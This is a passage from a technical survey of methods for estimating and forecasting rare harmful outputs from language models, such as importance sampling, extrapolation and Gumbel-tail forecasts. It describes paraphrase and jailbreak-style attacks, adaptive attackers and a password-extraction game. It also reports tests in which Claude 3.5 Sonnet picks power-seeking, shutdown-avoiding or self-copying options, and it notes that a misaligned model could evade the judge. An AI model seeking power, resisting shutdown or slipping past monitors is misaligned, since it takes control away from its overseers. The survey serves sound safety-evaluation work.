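The cancellation works only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every harmful answer the target model can give. Samples from the proposal model provide no information about an answer it never produces.

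Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, a refusal and two harmful answers, A and B.

| Answer | Target probability | Proposal probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9998 | 0.5 | counts as zero |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00015 | 0.3 | 0.0005 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.00025 |

The true harm probability is 0.0002. If ten samples from the proposal model contain five refusals, three copies of A and two of B, the estimate is $(3\times0.0005+2\times0.00025)/10=0.0002$. With four copies of A and one of B instead, it would be 0.000225. The standard error with ten samples is about 34% of the true value, and direct sampling would need about 42,000 answers to reach the same precision. Real models have far more than three possible answers, so the reduction in samples is much smaller for them.

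### When the weights explode

The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat Q)=\frac1k\left(\sum_x\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,h(x)-Q^2\right).$$

It becomes very large if the proposal model almost never gives a harmful answer that the target model gives more often. Suppose the proposal model in the example still refuses half the time, but gives A in nearly all other cases and B only once in a million. The weight of A is now 0.0003, and the weight of B is 50.

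A run of 1,000 samples has a 99.9% chance of containing no B, in which case the estimate is about 0.00015, a quarter too low. In the rare run that does contain B, the estimate is about 0.05, or 250 times the true value. The average over all runs is still correct, but no single run is likely to be close. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about 6.25 million samples with this proposal model, compared with 500,000 with direct sampling.

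Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. It is hard to notice because most runs give similar results. If the sample contains no B, every harmful answer in it has the same weight, so a check for uneven weights would not detect the problem.

Long answers add to the problem because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences between the two models multiply. If the proposal model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight of the whole answer is about 1/17,000.

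The ideal proposal model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target model gives them. Every weight would then equal $Q$, and one sample would be enough. But building this model requires already knowing how often and in what ways the target model fails.

### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by adjusting the target models' internal activations to make the models refuse less often. They chose the adjustment they expected to give the least variable estimates. With 1,000 answers per request, most of their estimates were close to the counts from 10,000 direct samples. They report that the method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000.

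The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. A request with a harm probability of one in 10,000 produces on average one harmful answer in the 10,000 direct samples, so the count is very uncertain. The comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. Among ten requests with a true harm probability of one in 100,000, about one would produce a harmful answer and enter the comparison, with a direct estimate ten times too high. Some importance sampling estimates are far lower still. The estimate for one request to Phi-4 was five in a trillion, too low to check with any feasible amount of direct sampling.

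Angell and colleagues also tested the method on harmless questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or make things up, using 20 questions for each fault. One hallucination question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. In one answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave it a scientific name and said it lived in the coastal waters of the Indo-Pacific.

The language model gpt-oss-120b scored each of these answers from 0 to 100 for both the fault and coherence. An answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50, which kept gibberish from counting as flattery or hallucination. For both models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

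### Rewording the request

Even an accurate harm probability applies only to the prompt's exact wording. Angell and colleagues asked another language model, Grok-3, for 25 paraphrases of each StrongREJECT request, without asking it to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four biosecurity-related requests, so the experiment covered the other 309.

Paraphrasing a prompt often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the worst paraphrase raised the estimate from about one in 8 million to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, from about one in a million to 0.19 for Phi-4, and from 0.0002 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B.

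The very small estimates for the original wordings are uncertain, so a direct check is more convincing. For each request in a subset of 100, the researchers sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate.

| Model | At least one harmful answer in 100, original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
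| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

The check confirms that importance sampling found wordings with much higher risk. But it compares each original wording with the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical paraphrase probably has a smaller effect.

Angell and colleagues found that the paraphrases generally kept the meaning of the originals, but a few of their published paraphrases are milder. In one original request about disputing a credit card charge, the user admits to wanting to trick a shop. The paraphrase leaves out the trick and asks for help proceeding legally. Some of the increase may therefore come from requests that sound more innocent, not from wording alone.

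Under either explanation, a safety test is more useful if it estimates the probability of harm for many phrasings of a request rather than one. People phrase the same request in many ways, and the probability for one phrasing is weak evidence about the others. Estimates for many phrasings can also support forecasts for untested prompts.

### Closed models, long answers and the judge

The method of Angell and colleagues requires access to the model's weights, so only the developers of most commercial models could use it on them. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only next-token probabilities and the ability to supply the beginning of an answer.

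The five models are also small, they don't reason at length before they answer, and each test consisted of a single request and answer. In principle, the formula extends to reasoning models if the weight covers the reasoning as well as the answer, and to conversations if there is a simulated user and the weight covers every turn. Both extensions make the text longer, and an agent's run can be longer still. Longer text adds more ratios to the product, which is likely to make the weights less stable.

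The method estimates how often the judge calls an answer harmful, which may differ from how often answers are actually harmful. Taking more samples doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Angell and colleagues note that a capable enough misaligned model could cause harm that the judge fails to detect.

### Random inputs and single tokens

In earlier work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the simpler problem of how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. The model always chose its most likely token, so all the randomness was in the input. Angell and colleagues instead fix the input and sample the answers at random.

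Wu and Hilton used models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words. They measured token probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

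One study compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce a given token, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. One extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns $n$ inputs into $n^2$ activations, or about 4 billion from 65,000 inputs.

Importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than direct sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation worth pursuing because importance sampling doesn't work if the search can't find any input that causes the failure. Extrapolation can give an estimate without such an input, although it assumes independence, which may be false.

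### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri apply extrapolation to whole answers in a forum report, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, where a rollout is one sampled answer. They blend the target model with a less safe version of it in different proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to estimate how often the unblended target complies.

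They found that when the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as the target's share of the blend increases. Suppose the rate is 10% at a 50% share and 1% at a 70% share. Each further 20 percentage points then divides the rate by ten, so the rate for the target itself should be about three in 10,000.

They tested this on Qwen 3 4B with requests from HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts. They kept the requests that the model had refused in all of 100 tries, and asked which of them it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen request the model complied with at least once gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen request it never complied with. Extrapolation reached the same AUROC as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

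This doesn't make the method better than one that saves a factor of 10 to 20 in estimating the probability itself. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the proposal model was just the less safe version of Qwen. Angell and colleagues had tuned their proposal models to keep the weights stable, so their method may be better than this test suggests.

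Extrapolation uses no weights that can grow extremely large, and it works with any pass-or-fail test, including a conversation with several turns. However, it is accurate only if the straight line continues beyond the measured range. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the pattern may not hold in other settings.

### Breaking a small probability into larger ones

A probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. Adaptive multilevel splitting uses this fact. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains, it writes the chance that a score $s$ reaches a high threshold as a product over intermediate levels $L_0<L_1<\dots<L_K$, where $L_0$ is minus infinity and $L_K$ is the threshold:

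$$\Pr(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{j=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_j\mid s\ge L_{j-1}).$$

The algorithm draws samples and sets the first level so that a reasonable share of them exceed it. It discards the rest, copies the ones it kept, and changes the copies at random while keeping them above the level. It then raises the level and repeats these steps until it reaches the threshold.

Splitting needs a score that rises gradually as answers get closer to the failure. The StrongREJECT judge is poorly suited to this because it has only five possible scores. If 9,999 answers in 10,000 score exactly 0, only one in 10,000 reaches any level above 0, so splitting has no more common intermediate level to start from.

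*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a similar sequence of levels in RARETRAP, a method for models whose weights are not available. At each level, the method collects prompt-response pairs of increasing severity. The pairs show what the failures look like as well as how likely they are.

Other methods intervene while the model is writing. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) extends many partial answers in parallel and uses learned functions called twists to steer them towards the desired ending. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (August 2026) combines this approach with multiple levels.

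*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the August paper, describes a method that requires no training. The original model writes every word, but the method shifts effort towards partial answers that seem likelier to end in harm. Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and only two have begun to comply with a harmful request. The algorithm can continue 50 copies from each group. The 50 refusing copies share a weight of 0.98, and the 50 complying copies share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five of the complying copies end in a harmful answer and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 0.002.

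The total weight of each group stays the same when the algorithm copies or discards answers, so the estimate is unbiased however the algorithm forms the groups. Poor groups only make the estimate more variable. The best version groups early text by the model's internal activations and later text by harm score. Another version uses only the score, so it doesn't need the activations.

### An outside test of the estimators

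Liu and colleagues compared their method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues. They ran each method five times on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. The table gives the error of the five-run average, relative to an estimate from 10,000 direct samples. The last column gives the calculated typical error (one standard deviation) for direct sampling with the same number of samples and runs.

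| Kind of request | Harm probability | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Importance sampling | Weighted Ensemble | Direct sampling, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.0259 | 54% | 31% | 14% | 11% |
| Hate and harassment | 0.0379 | 79% | 44% | 16% | 9% |
| Illegal goods | 0.0025 | 100% | 129% | 26% | 34% |

Weighted Ensemble was the most accurate of the three methods, but direct sampling would be expected to do about as well. These failures aren't rare enough to need a special method, since 1,024 direct samples would contain about 27 harmful answers to the disinformation request.

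A second test involved a much rarer event. A model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, continued an opening in which a girl finds a cabinet. It wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of Weighted Ensemble was as precise as direct sampling would be with about twice as many. By the same calculation, importance sampling would need about 1.6 times as many samples as direct sampling to reach the same variance, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo would need about 2.1 times as many.

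These results are far from the tenfold to twentyfold savings that Angell and colleagues reported. The prompts, models and measures of error differ, and Liu and colleagues were testing methods that competed with their own. A few very bad runs also weigh heavily in the variance. Direct sampling would find no toxic story in about 84% of runs of this size, whereas importance sampling returned zero in only 11%. A tester who wants a rough figure from one run might therefore still prefer importance sampling.

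Proposal models also did worse when Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity without drawing new samples. In a test with another story opening, the wider definition raised the true probability of a toxic story from 0.000044 to 0.00029. Importance sampling and twisted sequential Monte Carlo both underestimated the new probability by about 60%, because their samples were concentrated on stories that met the old definition. Versions of Weighted Ensemble that used the model's activations were within about 2%. A developer who revises a harm policy could reuse old Weighted Ensemble samples but would need new ones for the other two methods.

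### Events as rare as one in a billion

Methods that learn from examples of a failure have trouble starting when the failure is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to both the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues and twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Their method trains a copy of the target model as the proposal, using a signal that doesn't require observed failures. During training, it limits how far the copy moves from the original and tightens the limit if the importance weights become too uneven.

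They tested it on more than 300 events with two models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. One family of events, defined by whether particular tokens appeared in the output, had probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events in this family with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included.

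Because a few huge errors can dominate an average, Yang and colleagues measured the error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. With 128 samples from GPT-2 after training, this error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, for events rarer than one in 10 million. If the estimate is one in 100 million, the true probability could easily be one in 10 million or one in a billion.

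Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which makes repeated local changes to whole texts and favours changes that raise a score. It found no examples of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. They suggest that small changes to a text rarely lead from one isolated kind of failure to another.

They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. That is not practical for rare harmful answers, because checking an estimate of one in a billion by direct sampling would take billions of answers and a judge that almost never mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one.

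## Forecasting failures rarer than any in the test set

If a developer draws 1,000 test prompts at random from the million that users will send, the test has a one in 1,000 chance of including the worst one. Importance sampling can measure a tiny harm probability only for a prompt the developer already has. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use extrapolation to estimate the risk from prompts nobody has written yet. A hundred failed jailbreaks have different harm probabilities, even though they look the same in a test that records only whether each one worked. The pattern among the highest probabilities gives a clue to how bad the worst of 10,000 or 100,000 similar prompts would be.

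### Three measures of deployment risk

Let $Q(n)$ be the harm probability exceeded by one prompt in $n$. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of $n$ prompts with harm probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$.

| Quantity | Their name | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | Worst-query risk | The largest $p_i$ | $Q(n)$ |
| Share of prompts above a threshold $\tau$ | Behavior frequency | $\Pr(p>\tau)$ | $1/n'$, where $Q(n')=\tau$ |
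| Chance of at least one failure | Aggregate risk | $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$ | Simulation with values drawn from the test set and the forecast tail |

If a model answers each prompt once, very different distributions of risk can give the same chance of at least one failure. That chance is 63% if each of 100,000 prompts has a harm probability of 0.00001, even though the worst-prompt risk is tiny and no prompt exceeds a threshold of 0.1. It is also 63% if one prompt has a harm probability of 0.63 and the others have none. A developer could block that one prompt, but would have no particular prompt to block if the risk were spread evenly.

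### Fitting and extending the line

The Gumbel-tail method starts with an estimate of the harm probability $p$ of every test prompt. It converts each estimate to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can keep rising without implying a probability above 1.

The method then takes the ten highest scores and pairs each with its survival probability $S$, the share of all prompts that would score higher. For the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores, the usual estimate is $i/(m+1)$. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from a graph that Jones and colleagues used this rule. An ordinary least-squares fit gives a line

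$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

where $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. To find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, set $S=1/n$, solve for $\psi$, and convert back to a probability:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

Substituting one formula into the other gives $-\log Q(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor.

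Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that $p$ is $10^{-6}$ at the top 1% of prompts and $10^{-4}$ at the top 0.1%. Then $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the method assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The real method fits ten points in this range instead of two.

| Share of prompts | $-\log p$ | Score $\psi$ | $p$ on the line | $p$ on a bell curve through the same two points |
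|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Top 0.01% | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.001% | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Top 0.0001% | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 | 0.022 |

Between the two measured points, $p$ rises a hundredfold. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 1 at the top 0.001% and an impossible 100 at the next step.

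The same line gives the other two quantities. It puts about one prompt in 2.6 million above $p=0.1$. In a deployment of a million prompts, the top 1% alone would produce about 1.3 harmful answers on average. The chance of at least one is therefore about 73%, even though the worst prompt probably has a harm probability below about 0.1.

### Why a straight line?

The method's name comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions once it has been suitably rescaled, and one of these is the Gumbel. For a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$,

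$$S(x)=1-e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}}\approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\quad\text{for large }x,$$

so $\log S$ is close to a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$.

Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family because of an analogy with pretraining, where a model's loss falls as a power law in the amount of computation. Trying more prompts is also a form of optimisation, so they suggest that $-\log p$ for the best prompt might fall in the same way. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the method works.

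The theory also allows tails that aren't straight. Maxima of draws from a bell curve converge to a Gumbel distribution too, but the bell curve's tail bends. In the table, a bell curve and a straight line that agree at both measured points differ by a factor of three at one prompt in a million. Someone with only 1,000 test prompts would struggle to tell them apart, and Zhou warns that estimates of tail shape from language model scores are fragile. The evidence for the straight line therefore has to come from testing its forecasts.

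### Requests for dangerous information

The main test covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that lacked the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract a particular piece of harmful information. Jones and colleagues threw out prompts that already contained the key word of the answer. They tested the rest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024.

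In most experiments, $p$ was the probability that the model would respond with one fixed sentence containing the information. Computing this takes a single pass through the model, whereas sampling thousands of answers to every prompt would have taken too much compute. This $p$ is much smaller than the probability of a harmful answer in general, since a model can give the same information in many other words.

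Jones and colleagues divided the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each test set to forecast the worst prompt in its deployment set. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test set, which amounts to assuming that $-\log p$ is log-normal. The table gives the mean absolute error in orders of magnitude.

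| Quantity | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-prompt risk was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that, even with these misses, average absolute errors were below 0.02.

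The second row uses a different measure of harm, the probability that the model writes the key word after writing the sentence up to that point. These probabilities are larger, so some of them cross thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Jones and colleagues made forecasts only for cases in which essentially no test prompt had crossed the threshold, which are the cases in which a developer would need a forecast. The error of the log-normal forecasts grew with the test set, from 3.3 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 4.0 with 1,000. The ordinary prompts give the fitted curve the wrong shape at the top, and more data doesn't correct it.

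The simulated deployments used to estimate the chance of at least one failure had up to 500,000 prompts. Deployments of more than 100,000 prompts reused some of them, which slightly understates the true risk.

For safety, an underestimate is the worse mistake. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-prompt risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. But even a perfect value of $Q(n)$ would be too low in about 63% of deployments, because at least one of $n$ prompts exceeds it with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$. The 34% rate therefore suggests that the Gumbel-tail method's fitted line tends to overshoot.

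Schwarzer and Niekum explain how this can happen. On a log scale, the highest score in a test is on average rarer than the rule $i/(m+1)$ implies. The scores then seem to climb faster with rarity than they do, so the extended line ends up too high. This error is on the safe side, but nobody chose its size, which varies from one tail to another.

### Why one figure is 86% and another 72%

Jones and colleagues say in their introduction and in Anthropic's summary of the work that 86% of misuse forecasts are within a factor of ten. That higher rate is for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, while the 72% covers every combination of sizes, including test sets of only 100 prompts.

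Larger test sets made the forecasts much more accurate. For deployments of 10,000 prompts, the mean error fell from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.29 with 1,000. The 86% is therefore the fairer figure for a developer with about a thousand test prompts, though it rests on fewer forecasts, because a pool of 100,000 prompts can supply many separate deployments of 10,000 but only one of 90,000.

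### Forecasts from sampled answers

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts per substance and calculated the share that contained the key word. They increased the sample to 500 answers if fewer than ten prompts had produced any such answer, because the method needs ten usable scores and an estimate of zero doesn't provide one, since its logarithm is infinite.

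The forecasts of worst-prompt risk were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. When the highest harm probability was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in deployment, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. This figure does not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

The error is far below the 1.7 of the main test, but the comparison makes the method look more accurate than it is. The harm probabilities here were much higher, and if a forecast and the true probability both lie between 0.1 and 1, they can't differ by more than a factor of ten. The deployments were also smaller, at 10,000 prompts or fewer.

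A developer could draw fewer samples by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the ten worst. Angell and colleagues propose using their importance sampling estimates to reduce the number further.

### Power-seeking answers and red-teaming budgets

Jones and colleagues also looked at failures that no user is trying to cause. Companies that build products on a language model give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, and some instructions might make bad behaviour more likely. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and law. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse existing policies or choose the power-seeking option, which is to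 create new policies that reshape how the agency governs.

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing the misaligned option. For the worst system prompt, the forecast was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no system prompt in the test had pushed $p$ above 0.5, which is when a developer would otherwise see no sign of trouble. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

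The Gumbel-tail method had a much clearer lead in forecasting the share of system prompts that would make the model choose the misaligned option. Its mean error was 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.10 for the other method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may be weak evidence of what it would do in an open-ended task.

The forecasts can also guide red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. Testers might generate attack prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or, at 10 to 100 times the price, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet's prompts may be better, but the same budget buys many more of Haiku's. Jones and colleagues forecast the most effective prompt each model would generate within a fixed budget and chose the model with the higher forecast.

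Across 223 settings, this was the right choice 63% of the time, only modestly better than the 54% from always picking the more common winner. It was right 79% of the time when the two results actually differed by more than two orders of magnitude, so mistakes were more common when the difference was smaller and a wrong choice mattered less.

### The worst of n unseen rewordings

Angell and colleagues made forecasts without fitting a tail at all. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most $\tau$, and deployment prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, all $n$ of them stay at or below $\tau$ with probability $F(\tau)^n$. The chance that the worst one exceeds it is

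$$\Pr\Big(\max_{1\le i\le n}p_i>\tau\Big)=1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If 1% of test prompts exceed the threshold, for example, the worst of 100 new prompts exceeds it with a probability of 63%.

To check this, they used their 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, or 7,725 prompts. They put a random 30% in a test set and treated the other 70% as the deployment. They estimated the harm probabilities by importance sampling, so the forecasts didn't depend on a single fixed sentence. The share $F(\tau)$ from the test set closely predicted the worst-case risk among the unseen prompts at several thresholds.

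The check is easier than it sounds because the deployment contains only new wordings of requests that are already in the test set. A random split puts about seven or eight rewordings of each request in the test set and the rest in the deployment. The result is still not trivial, since rewording alone can change the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. Keeping whole requests out of the test set would make the check harder.

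The formula also can't forecast failures beyond the range of the test. If none of the roughly 2,300 test prompts exceeds $\tau$, the estimate of $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the forecast risk is zero for any number of new prompts. To get a nonzero forecast, a developer has to assume something about the shape of the tail, as the Gumbel-tail method does.

### Curved tails and missing kinds of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the Gumbel-tail forecast into parts. Measured on the score $\psi$, the forecast for the worst deployment prompt minus its true value is

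$$T+C-G+\text{a remainder}.$$

$T$ is the noise from fitting a line to a few random points, including the overshoot described above. $C$ comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too high if the scores thin out faster than an exponential, as in a bell curve, and too low if they thin out more slowly. $G$ applies when deployment contains a rare and risky kind of prompt that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

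Suppose the line in the worked example is exactly right for ordinary prompts, but one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that succeeds half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including the trick, but a deployment of a million would include about ten such prompts, and the worst-prompt risk would be 0.5 instead of the forecast 0.065. Fitting the line more carefully would not help, because the ordinary prompts contain no information about the trick.

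Something like this may happen with real users. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The risk was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to about 2,000 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

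The eleven results are not independent, since they use the same collection of prompts, and the first word of a reply is a narrow measure of harm. Still, the forecast errors are in the opposite direction from those of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high. The difference in prompts is a plausible reason. In each of Jones and colleagues' misuse tests, one model wrote the prompts from one set of instructions, so the risks of those prompts probably form a smoother tail than the risks of prompts from thousands of people.

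Forecasts can also become less accurate the further they extrapolate. The tests by Jones and colleagues mostly extrapolated over one to three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a day of ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025 would take more than six. They argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot, but a small bend in the tail can cause a larger error at that distance. In the worked example, the line gives a harm probability of 0.45 at one prompt in a billion, and the bell curve gives 0.14.

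### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

All of these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, but Schwarzer and Niekum did, using a game in which a small model must keep a password secret while users try to extract it. When the test set contained only the mildest family of attacks and deployment contained the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

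There is a proof that two prompt distributions can be almost identical by standard measures, including KL divergence, and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. A developer therefore can't rule out such a difference by showing that the test prompts resemble real traffic overall.

The evidence is more encouraging for average failure rates. OpenAI compared how often undesirable behaviours occurred on WildChat prompts and in its own production traffic. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the predictions from WildChat were within about a factor of ten of the production rate. However, these behaviours were common enough to count in both datasets, and accurate predictions for them don't guarantee accurate predictions for the worst prompt in a million.

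A developer with access to real traffic can do better by having a new model answer recent conversations before its release. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and points out that simulating more traffic covers more of what the model might do. The method still loses precision for very rare failures, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* notes, so a tail forecast would be a natural addition. The choice of prompts matters, since in that paper's experiments on excessively long and repetitive answers, the estimated probabilities for a model varied substantially when the researchers changed the prompt distribution.

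### Copied prompts and persistent users

The forecasts treat prompts as independent draws, but people copy prompts that work. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.017 probably won't produce a harmful answer if one person sends it once. If that person posts it online and a hundred others try it, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 82%. Copying can also make a deployment less varied than its size suggests. If a million messages consist of 100,000 prompts sent ten times each, their worst-prompt risk is only that of 100,000 prompts.

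Attackers who adapt are a more serious problem. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse tests to attackers who don't change their prompts in response to the model. A real attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, keep whatever brought the model closer to complying, and try again. After a few rounds, the attacker may be using prompts that random sampling would almost never produce, so setting $n$ to the number of attempts and reading $Q(n)$ off the line would understate the risk.

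Developers can search for such prompts themselves with automated attacks. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss real ones if it covers the wrong kinds of prompt. They also suggest updating the forecast during deployment, using the highest harm probabilities seen so far in live traffic. The forecast would then account for new kinds of prompt as users began to send them, although the first successful attack of a new kind could still come before the forecast changed.

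## How far a measured tail can be trusted

Sampling error and judge error both affect a measured tail. A tail percentile depends on the few scores near it, so it can change a lot from one test to the next. A judge that is usually right may also be wrong about the outputs it scores highest. The examples here use harm scores, but sampling error affects percentiles of proxy reward in the same way.

### How many scores lie in the tail

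If a tester scores answers to 700 prompts, about 7 of the scores should lie above the true 99th percentile, though by chance it could be 3 or 11. In about 97% of such tests, between 2 and 12 scores lie above it, so the true percentile is between the 13th highest and the 2nd highest score. That range is therefore a 95% confidence interval, which must contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests.

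*Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) gives the general formula. With $n$ independent scores sorted from lowest to highest as $X_{(1)},\dots,X_{(n)}$, and $x_u$ as the true $u$-quantile,

$$\Pr\big(X_{(k)}\le x_u\le X_{(l)}\big)=\sum_{s=k}^{l-1}\binom ns u^s(1-u)^{n-s}.$$

The right-hand side contains only ranks, so the formula works for both heavy and light tails, but the interval is much wider for a heavy tail. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true 99th percentile is 2.3, and the interval from 700 scores typically runs from about 2.1 to 2.8. If the chance of exceeding $x$ instead falls as $1/x^2$, the true 99th percentile is 10, and the interval typically runs from about 7 to 19.

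A 95% interval of this kind for the 99th percentile requires at least 299 scores, and with exactly 299 it runs from the lowest score in the sample to the highest. The minimum is 2,995 for the 99.9th percentile and 29,956 for the 99.99th. The method also can't give an interval for the difference between two models' percentiles, as *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* (2022) points out, so comparing them requires another method.

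Tail averages also depend on few scores. *SHARP*'s average over the worst 5% of 901 prompts uses about 45. Its standard error is larger than that of an ordinary average of 45 scores, by about 40% in an exponential tail, because the cut-off for the worst 5% also varies by chance. In a $1/x^2$ tail, the variance is infinite, and one extreme score can account for most of the average.

These calculations assume independent prompts. If the 700 prompts are 28 requests in 25 wordings each, and a model tends to respond similarly to all wordings of a request, the sample provides far less information than 700 independent prompts would.

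### No failures in 1,000 trials

If a model fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

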